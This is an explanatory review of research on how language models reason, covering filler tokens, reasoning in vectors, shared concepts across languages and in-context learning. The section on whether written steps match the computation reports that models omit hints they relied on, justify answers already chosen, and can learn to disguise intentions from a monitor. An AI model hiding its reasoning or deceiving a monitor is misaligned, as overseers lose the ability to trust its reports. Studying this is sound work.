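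These networks had no pretraining on text. Among LLMs, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests, but some larger models now benefit from them without special training. The tasks in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) included short chains of equations, such as "If *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, what is 3*y* − 79?" (*y* is 81, so the answer is 164.) Dots or other filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on such problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Neither model had learned through reinforcement learning to write chains of thought. Kimi K2.5 had, but when the researchers prevented it from reasoning in words, filler raised its score from 31% to 46%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, its score rose only from 21% to 24%.

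Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values, such as 81, from the activations at the dots. Replacing those activations with ones from a similar problem with a different *y* changed the model's answer 35% of the time, so the model was using what it had computed there. But the calculation still proceeded layer by layer, much as it does when a model answers immediately. When the model wrote its steps in words, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it.

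### Steps from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps a model writes have to be about the problem it is solving. They trained networks with about 380 million weights, and no pretraining on language, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Most of the networks had to write a log of the squares considered, in the format of the standard search algorithm A*, before giving the path. For some networks, the researchers paired every maze in the training data with the log from a different maze.

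Networks trained to give only the path solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained with the right logs solved 79.9%, and those trained with the wrong logs solved 83.3%. In a second experiment, on cave-like mazes, networks trained with the wrong logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with the right logs.

Each wrong log recorded a correct search of a similar maze, so the logs may still have taught the networks how such mazes are laid out. The extra tokens gave the networks more room for computation, as dots do. How consistently the logs were wrong also seems to matter. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a few of the logs, accuracy fell, but it recovered as they swapped more. Presumably a network can learn to ignore logs that are always irrelevant, but this is harder when the logs are sometimes right.

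This is strong evidence that training on intermediate steps can help for reasons unrelated to their content, but weaker evidence about how LLMs solve open-ended problems. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an LLM with 8 billion weights, but they also used mazes. A network need not write down intermediate results to solve a maze of fixed size, because the theorems rule out direct answers only as problems grow without limit. LLMs trained on ordinary text can depend heavily on the content of the steps, at least when they read them. In the experiment with shuffled solutions to AIME problems, models could use the right words in the wrong order, but they almost never answered correctly when random words replaced them.

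### Reasoning in vectors

If a model needs to store intermediate results but doesn't need words, it could pass its activations forward directly. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a system called Coconut that does this. Their motivation was partly that the brain's language network is mostly inactive during reasoning. An ordinary LLM reduces the output of its last layer to one token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the output, a long list of numbers called a vector, back in. A vector can carry far more information than a token, which carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

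The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors, starting with the first step. They tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, which requires finding a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" that leads to the right conclusion. The table also gives results for versions that used blank tokens instead of vectors, or removed the written steps without replacing them.

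| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors, replacing written steps gradually | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Blank tokens, replacing written steps gradually | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Written steps gradually removed | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors, with no written steps in training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On school mathematics, vectors gave two-thirds of the gain that written steps gave, with about a third as many tokens. Vectors also did better than blank tokens, so the content the model passed forward mattered, not just the amount of computation.

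On ProsQA, vectors did much better than written steps. Hao and colleagues explain that a vector can keep several routes open, whereas writing a word commits the model to one. They found signs of this when they made the model switch to words partway through. In one problem, it gave the highest probability first to one branch and then to another. But the model did almost as well on ProsQA with blank tokens instead of vectors, or with no extra tokens, so most of the advantage must come from the gradual training.

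By the end of its training, Coconut could solve problems without writing any steps, but it had needed written solutions to learn how. When it was trained without them, using the vectors worked no better than answering immediately.

Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) pretrained Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. They report that more repetitions improve its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, and suggest that it can capture reasoning that is hard to put into words.

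In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that extra repetitions helped Huginn much less when it had to answer GSM8K questions immediately. It solved 3.1% with four repetitions, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient marking. A shortage of layers can't explain this, because even with 16 repetitions, the equivalent of 68 layers, Huginn was right only 19% of the time on sums as short as (9 + 8) × 2. Lu and colleagues also found little sign in its activations that the intermediate result appeared before the final answer.

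*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites work showing that, in theory, a model that repeats its layers can do any deterministic calculation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. Huginn's difficulty therefore more likely comes from what it learned than from its architecture. Its pretraining text contained worked solutions that it could imitate in writing, but nothing in the text showed how to use each repetition.

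These results come from models much smaller than the best ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that most studies of reasoning in vectors have used small models, and extends the tests to 8 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek V3. Larger models might learn to reason this way much better. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each time a model repeats its layers, it becomes slower and, in standard implementations, uses more memory.

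### Do the written steps match the computation?

A chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite a study in which researchers put hints in the prompt. Reasoning models that relied on a hint often did not mention it, and in some settings they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Brauer and colleagues also cite studies in which models gave plausible explanations that left out a bias in the prompt or seemed to justify an answer already chosen.

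The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. This is easy to check in mazes, because software can test every line of a log. In Valmeekam and colleagues' second experiment, when the network trained on the right logs found a correct path, its log was valid 81% of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The share of mazes solved rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid log fell to 43%. Reasoning models also learn largely from whether their final answers are right, so their written steps could drift in a similar way, though this is much harder to measure in ordinary prose.

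*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating a chain of thought as data stored for the model's next step rather than as an explanation in English. This helps explain when the text should be informative. A hint can influence an answer within a single pass through the layers, so the model doesn't need to write about it. In a long calculation, however, the model has to write down results that its layers cannot carry forward. Brauer and colleagues cite a similar argument that models have trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor when the task requires a chain of thought. But the stored results do not have to be in plain English, and training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to disguise its intentions.

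Users often can't examine the steps a reasoning model writes out. *Position* (2025), which criticises calling these steps thoughts, notes that some companies show only a summary.

### What language contributes

The experiments on school mathematics are the best evidence that language provides more than memory. Blank tokens helped GPT-2 only after it had learned from written solutions, and Huginn needed to write out its steps even though it could repeat its layers as many times as the researchers liked. Both models seem to have relied on methods they had learned from text. Those methods use equations as well as sentences, so the evidence supports a role for written methods more clearly than for English grammar.

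DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding it for its answers and not for how well it explained its steps. R1-Zero still reasoned in words, but it sometimes mixed languages within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek later rewarded the successor model, R1, for keeping to one language, and reported that this slightly lowered its performance. So a model can reason well in text that is awkward for people to read. But R1-Zero's base model had been trained on human writing, so its use of words does not show that words are the best medium for reasoning.

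Rothschild thinks reasoning models support his view of natural language as a medium of thought. They show that a model can use language this way and that it solves harder problems when it does, but not that the medium has to be language. The theorems require only symbols, and Coconut did part of its reasoning with vectors, although it needed written examples to learn the method.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten compare a model's written steps to inner speech, and note that the steps improve performance on many tasks but not all. The comparison is limited because people can carry intermediate results forward without sentences, as S.A. showed when he could still calculate after losing most of his language. An ordinary transformer can keep calculating beyond its last layer only by producing another token. In that respect, its chain of thought is more like pencil and paper than inner speech, because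 a person can do a short sum without pencil and paper but soon finds longer ones impossible.

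## Do multilingual models share concepts across languages?

Multilingual LLMs share many concepts across languages. When a model processes the same sentence in French and in Chinese, its middle layers respond similarly, and experiments show that this shared activity affects the answer. But in models trained mostly on English, the activity lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. A model may also get a fact right in one language and wrong in another.

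A shared concept representation is internal activity that stands for the same meaning whatever language the text is in. If a model reasons with such representations, its reasoning is in one sense separate from any particular language. That might help explain how R1-Zero could mix languages in one chain of thought and still reason well. The reasoning would still not be separate from language in general, because models acquire these representations largely by learning from text.

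### The opposite of "small"

A single neuron in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of features, patterns that each tend to stand for one thing, such as a word, a mood or a step in a calculation. They can then trace which features influence others and check the result by changing those features in the original model.

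In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, shares concepts across languages. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model's computation had separate parts that they could replace one at a time.

| Part | Shared between languages? | Effect of replacing it |
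|---|---|---|
| The word "small" | Yes | With "hot" instead, the model gives the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The idea of an opposite | Yes | With "synonym" instead, it gives a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | No | With another language instead, it gives the same answer in that language |

The replacements for "small" and "opposite" came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. But to get a synonym, the researchers had to set the new features to several times their normal strength. Of the 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had much influence on the answer in all three.

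To test how widely features are shared across languages, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in translations of the same paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to each language, and those in the middle layers were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, where similar spelling can't explain the overlap. However, Claude wrote the translations, which may follow the originals more closely than a person's would.

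The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also can't show how a model's attention selects earlier words, and that selection seems to be how the idea of an opposite turns "small" into "large".

### Reading the middle layers

A simpler tool, the logit lens, works on any openly released model. To choose a token, a model compares the vector from its last layer with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison early, at layer *j*:

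probability of token *t* at layer *j* ∝ e^(*h*ⱼ · *u*ₜ),

where *h*ⱼ is the vector after layer *j* and *u*ₜ is the stored vector for token *t*. The more the two vectors point the same way, the more likely the token.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models, whose pretraining text was almost 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the logit lens produced nothing meaningful. It favoured the English word "flower" from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

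Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English. The logit lens results don't show that the model translates everything into English first, because the lens can only turn a vector into a token. If a vector stood for flowers in general, the lens would still produce whichever word for "flower" was nearest. Wendler and colleagues also found that most of what the middle layers contain has little to do with the choice of the next word, so the lens cannot detect it.

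### Moving a concept between sentences

Reading a model's activity does not show whether the model uses that activity. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) by copying activity from one prompt to another in the smallest Llama-2 model. The first prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the second was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

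| Layer copied | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to 16 | "Limone", the Italian for "lemon" |
| 17 to 31 | "Libro", the Italian for "book" |

The model apparently settles on the output language before it retrieves the concept, so copying a middle layer changes the language and leaves the lemon alone. However, it might still have a separate representation of "book" for each language and a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues took the activity for "book" from prompts in five languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged it. If each vector is the sum of a meaning and a language, then

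average = meaning of "book" + average of the five languages,

and the meaning survives. If meaning and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot translate.

When the researchers inserted activity averaged across languages into a prompt that asked for a Chinese translation, the model translated "book" more reliably than it did with activity from a single language. Averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Six other models, with between 2 billion and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. Models could also write a definition of the averaged concept.

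All the concepts were simple, and most were things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no equivalent in most languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Such words are the least likely to have a shared representation.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea to whole sentences and to text outside natural language. They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence produced activity more similar to its translation's than to an unrelated sentence's. The same was true of sums written in numerals and in words, such as "5+3" and "five plus three".

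They also used English words to change a model's arithmetic. While Llama-3 was completing "4=1+", they added the difference between its activity for "two" and for "three". The model then wrote 2 instead of 3, and often corrected the sum by adding another 1, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best setting, this worked for more than 90% of the sums. So the model was using the shared activity to calculate, not just to choose a word.

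### Grammar is shared too

Inside a model, languages share grammatical concepts as well as meaning. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent grammatical properties such as plural, past tense and gender. They used texts in 23 languages and two models: Llama 3, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23, designed for those 23 languages.

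For each language and grammatical property, researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the property from the model's activity, then listed the 32 features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the classifiers' accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced accuracy almost as much.

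They then had Llama 3 translate sentences while they fixed one feature at a high value. This was often enough to make a translation plural, for example, or put it in the past tense, whichever language the model was writing in. For some properties, one feature was not enough.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found something similar for word order. The neurons that models use to judge real grammatical patterns also influenced their judgements of the same kinds of patterns when they were made up of nonsense words.

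These results make it harder to treat sharing as a sign of thought without language, because models also share grammatical gender between languages, and gender has very little to do with reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a network with limited weights reuses whatever it can. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that this saves the model from learning the same thing separately for each language. They also found about as much sharing in Llama 3 as in Aya, so sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages.

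### Neutral, or tilted towards English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four models write hundreds of sentences in several languages, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Aya had learned from the most languages and Gemma from the fewest. The words that appeared first in English were mainly nouns and verbs. When Llama wrote in French, for instance, "lac" appeared first as "lake", but "du" and "le" did not appear in English.

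Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding activity taken from sentences about it. Activity from English sentences worked better than activity from sentences in the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were neutral, every language would work about equally well.

That argument is good evidence that models favor English in some way, but it does not show that the concept space itself does. A model that has read far more English may represent "animal" more precisely when it reads English, even if the space is neutral. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 to write more positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese, and found that steering with English words worked about as well as steering with words in the language of the text. Schut's own results also include evidence that languages share concepts. When a model's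 activity for a question about a capital city was blended across two languages, the model could still name the city with little loss of accuracy.

The tilt toward English seems to come from the training data rather than from English itself. Wu and colleagues tested Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, and found that its middle layers were closest to Chinese words even when it was reading English. They also tested BLOOM, whose training text was more evenly divided. Its middle layers had no clear main language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still produced similar activity in BLOOM, so a model can share meanings across languages without using any language as an intermediary.

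Lindsey and colleagues reconcile these findings most convincingly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for meaning are multilingual, but they have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. To answer in French, the model needs extra features that promote the French word. English is therefore more like the default output language than the language of thought. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar division in a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models' representations are nearly identical across languages, and later layers turn them into a particular language.

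The tilt toward English could still affect which concepts a model uses. Languages draw different distinctions, and a model that learned its concepts mostly from English may lack distinctions that English speakers rarely make. Wendler and colleagues suggest testing for this, for example with concepts that carry different emotions in different languages.

### Removing what is specific to a language

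If reasoning takes place in a shared space, traces of a particular language might get in its way. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, averaged a model's activity over many questions in each language and identified the directions in which these averages differed. They then removed that part from the middle layers while the model worked:

new activity = old activity − λ × language-specific part,

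where λ sets how much to remove. They did this to ten models, including several reasoning models, and tested them on school mathematics in 11 languages. Average scores rose by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The gains were usually larger on tests of commonsense and general knowledge. When the researchers intervened in the upper layers instead, the models often stopped answering in the language of the question.

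In one small model, the intervention raised the mathematics score from 55.8% to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on translated mathematics problems raised it to 60.3%, so the intervention achieved most of that gain without any training.

The smallest gains may be noise, since Zhao and colleagues report baseline scores for that same model that differ by 0.6 points. After the intervention, a model's activity for other languages also moved towards its activity for English, and with stronger interventions the model increasingly answered in English. The gains might therefore come from moving problems into the model's best language rather than from separating reasoning from language. However, scores on the English questions also rose in seven of the ten models, usually only slightly.

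In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified the weights in six models that mattered most for English, Chinese and French together, and those that mattered mainly for one of them. They set the top 1% of each group to zero, then measured how well each model's activity predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

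Without the shared weights, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. Removing the weights for a single language had a smaller effect, which was greatest in native speakers of that language. Removing English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

The 60% figure is less informative than it looks, because removing the shared weights ruined the models. In one of them, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far more than its vocabulary size, so it predicted text worse than random guessing would. Little can be learned from a model this damaged, as Cui and colleagues partly acknowledge. The smaller lesions left the models working, so they are better evidence, and they suggest a largely shared system with some specialisation for each language. But the effects were mainly in the brain's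 language areas, so they are evidence about how people and models understand language and provide little evidence about how either reasons.

### The same question in two languages

If a model's concepts were fully shared across languages, it should give the same answer in every language. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tested this with factual questions chosen from multiple-choice questions that Chinese, Korean and Arabic researchers had collected. Models answered each question in its original language and in an English translation.

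| Correct answers: original / English | Chinese questions | Korean questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 60% / 54% | 64% / 60% | 62% / 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 64% / 59% | 66% / 63% | 71% / 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% / 53% | 70% / 62% | 80% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 72% / 61% | 78% / 68% | 84% / 77% |

The models usually did better in the original language, although they were trained on far more English text. The exceptions were Mistral and Llama on the Arabic questions, and both had less multilingual post-training than the other two models. Some of the difference may come from the translations, because Kang and Kim used Google Translate, which could have obscured names or technical terms.

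Kang and Kim also told the models to think in another language. When Gemini was given the Chinese questions translated into English and told to think in Chinese, its score rose from 61% to 64%. This closed less than a third of the gap with its score on the Chinese originals, so the model had knowledge that the English questions did not reliably bring out. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

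A model can share concepts across languages without sharing every fact. It may have one representation of "festival" and one of "autumn" for all languages, but it can learn that a particular festival falls in autumn only from text that mentions this. If all of that text is in Korean, the model's recall of the fact may depend partly on Korean names and phrases, and an English translation may not trigger it. By contrast, people write about capital cities in every language, which is probably why Schut and colleagues found that models processed them in similar layers regardless of language.

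### What kind of code is it?

The shared representations resemble Fodor's language of thought in some respects. They are separate from any natural language, and at least some of them combine. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "opposite" combines with "hot" as well as with "small". Wu and colleagues also compared models' activity on sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with their activity on logical formulas that state who did what to whom. The activity for a sentence was closer to the activity for the correct formula than for one with the two names swapped, although both formulas contain the same words. BLOOM, probably the weakest model they tested, did little better than chance.

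But Fodor's inner code has to exist before a person learns their first word, whereas an LLM acquires its code while it learns languages. If that code counts as a language of thought, then at least one kind of learner can acquire one from text, which weakens Fodor's reason for thinking that it must come first. We also wouldn't expect a code that existed before any language to be closer to English in one model and to Chinese in another.

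A second possibility is that the sharing is a by-product of the training data, since the web contains many translations and people write about the same things in every language. This could well explain where the shared representations come from, but they also affect the model's output. When researchers move or change them, the model's answers change in predictable ways.

Comparing text models with image models helps show which part of the training data makes representations similar. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because all the data reflect the same world. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used a mathematical transformation to match the activity of text-only models to that of separately trained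 image models. An image model trained without captions has nothing like a translation to learn from. If its representations still resemble a text model's, the subject matter that images and text share must be at least part of the reason.

This evidence has limits, partly because researchers had to fit the transformation. The two kinds of model therefore arrange concepts similarly but do not use the same code. People also choose what to photograph, much as they choose what to write about. Wu and colleagues found a closer match in models that process both pictures and text. In LLaVA, for example, the token nearest to a patch of plain colour was the name of that colour up to about 20% of the time. But LLaVA is built on a text model and learned from pictures and text together, so its training included something much like translation.

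The evidence best fits a code that belongs to no single language, which the model builds from all the languages it has read, in proportion to how much of each it has read. This explains why Llama tilts towards English, Baichuan tilts towards Chinese and BLOOM has no clear tilt. It also explains the shared grammar, which a code for pure thought would not need. If this is right, a model can think without using French or Chinese in particular, but its concepts still come from text.

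To find out how much shared concepts depend on translations, researchers could train a model on two languages after removing every translation and bilingual page. They could then train a second model the same way, but with the two languages covering different subjects, such as cooking in one and engineering in the other. If only the first model shared concepts across languages, the common subject matter would explain the sharing.

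## Did one advance unlock the general abilities of language models?

The general abilities of LLMs probably didn't come from one advance. Learning from examples in a prompt, following instructions and reasoning in steps each made the models much more capable, but none of them accounts for those abilities by itself. All three work best in large models pretrained on a great deal of text, and most of the benefits of pretraining grew gradually.

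### Five tests

A single unlock should pass five tests:

- Sudden arrival: many abilities appear within a short stretch of training, or between one model and a slightly better one.
- Breadth: the new abilities have little to do with one another.
- Necessity: models without the advance lack these abilities.
- No substitute: developers cannot get the same abilities from more of something they already had, such as text, computing or attempts at each problem.
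- Rapid growth afterwards: progress is faster after the advance than before it.

Giving a chatbot a calculator would immediately make it better at arithmetic, but that improvement is too narrow to count as unlocking general abilities. Making a model ten times larger would improve many abilities, but usually gradually.

Necessity is the most informative test, because two things can appear together without one causing the other.

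### Learning from examples in the prompt

Until 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could often do a task from a few dozen examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. GPT-3 is a base model, so it acquired this ability, called in-context learning, by predicting text, without any post-training.

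| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Unscrambling a word spelled backwards | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The examples helped GPT-3 most when it had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into words. Web pages rarely contain such strings, so the model probably had to work out the task from the prompt. Examples helped little with trivia, where the question already makes the task clear. GPT-3 did better on the analogies than the average college applicant, who scored 57%, but it could not reverse a word even when given a hundred examples.

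GPT-3 could also use in-context learning for tasks as varied as translation, arithmetic and using invented words. This ability developed gradually as models grew. When Brown and colleagues compared eight model sizes, scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and they rose faster when the prompt included examples.

### A circuit that appears suddenly

Something more abrupt happens during training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Take the meaningless sequence K 4 R 9 K. The best guess for the next token is 4, because 4 followed K last time. Two heads in different layers work together to find it:

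1. The earlier head records on each token which token came just before it, so the 4 carries the information "after K".
2. At the second K, the later head, called the induction head, searches for a token that carries "after K" and finds the 4.
3. The induction head copies the 4, which makes the model more likely to write it next.

This works for any pair of tokens, so a model can continue sequences that it never met in training.

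Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the prediction penalty is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (*e*^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period.

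In small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. One-layer networks cannot normally form these heads, and they hardly improved. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, these networks improved too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together.

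But copying cannot explain every kind of in-context learning. If a prompt lists Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and then gives Egypt, the answer "Cairo" is nowhere in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that learning from examples depends mainly on other heads, called task heads here, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". In models with more than a billion weights, removing only the induction heads that were not also task heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. But many task heads had started out as induction heads, so copying might have been a necessary step in forming them.

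To test this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a network with a billion weights without rewarding it for copying. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, the training program ignored the network's prediction of the second token, which excluded about 32% of the tokens. The network became 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, and it never went through the sudden change. Yet it learned tasks like naming capitals at about the same point in training as an ordinary network. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary network 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary network 15.1%.

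The experiment shows that this kind of learning does not require the sudden change. It does not show that models can do without induction heads entirely, because the network still formed some weak ones. Another mechanism can do most of the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary ones, although the rest of the network formed only 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

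Ordinary transformers seem to need induction heads to copy. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after all their induction heads were removed. Induction heads are therefore a sudden advance in copying, but they did not unlock general abilities.

### Does in-context learning need language?

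In-context learning can develop from data that is not language. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. The networks then had to label characters they had not seen in training, using a few examples in the same sequence.

Transformers developed in-context learning only if the training data contained many characters that were each rare overall, and if characters came in bursts, with one appearing several times in the same sequence. In-context learning was also stronger when a character's label could change from one sequence to the next. Ordinary text has all three properties. The name "Dursley" is rare in English but frequent in a Harry Potter novel, and "bank" means different things in different articles.

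An older design, the recurrent network, did not learn in context from the same data at the same size. So in these experiments, the ability required both a transformer and data with the right statistics. Language may help partly because its words are distributed in this way, much as brackets gave networks a head start by making them look back at earlier tokens. But labelling characters is a narrow skill, so these experiments provide little evidence about where a model's knowledge and methods of reasoning come from.

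### Following instructions

Base models often continue a request instead of carrying it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 datasets of language tasks as written instructions and fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on them. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task left out of the fine-tuning. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests. Fine-tuning on the same tasks without the instructions worked much less well.

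Scale mattered too, because the same fine-tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new types of task. The fine-tuning also did little for tasks that already amounted to continuing a text, such as finishing a sentence sensibly.

OpenAI's InstructGPT also used people's preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a second model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer, and rewarded GPT-3 for answers the second model rated highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71%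 if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

People may prefer an answer because it does what they asked, and a model can do that without knowing more or reasoning better. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation until the researchers mixed some of the original text prediction back into its training.

### How little data it takes

Instruction tuning can work with little data, which suggests that it doesn't teach models most of what they can do. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 examples. People then compared the new model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's, or better, 43% of the time, and as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, or better, 65% of the time. LIMA could also hold a conversation,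 although none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers more evidence for it. Fine-tuning a base model on answers alone, with no instructions, or on a single task such as writing poems, makes it follow instructions.

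The hypothesis explains reasoning less well. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a thousand mathematics problems improved a model's math skills far more than LIMA's thousand general examples did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

Some of this disagreement arises because "already present" is vague. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the idea measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a given score on a task when it can use a model's weights. The program can contain examples, a prompt or changes to the weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to get strong results from a pretrained model. Reaching the model's best possible results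 usually took megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training could shorten the program by several orders of magnitude.

Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to follow instructions, including practice at answering questions. LLaMA's pretraining text, for example, contained questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people help each other. Post-training makes a model far easier to use. Instruction tuning suddenly made models more useful, but it probably did not give them most of the abilities people then noticed.

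### From chain of thought to reasoning models

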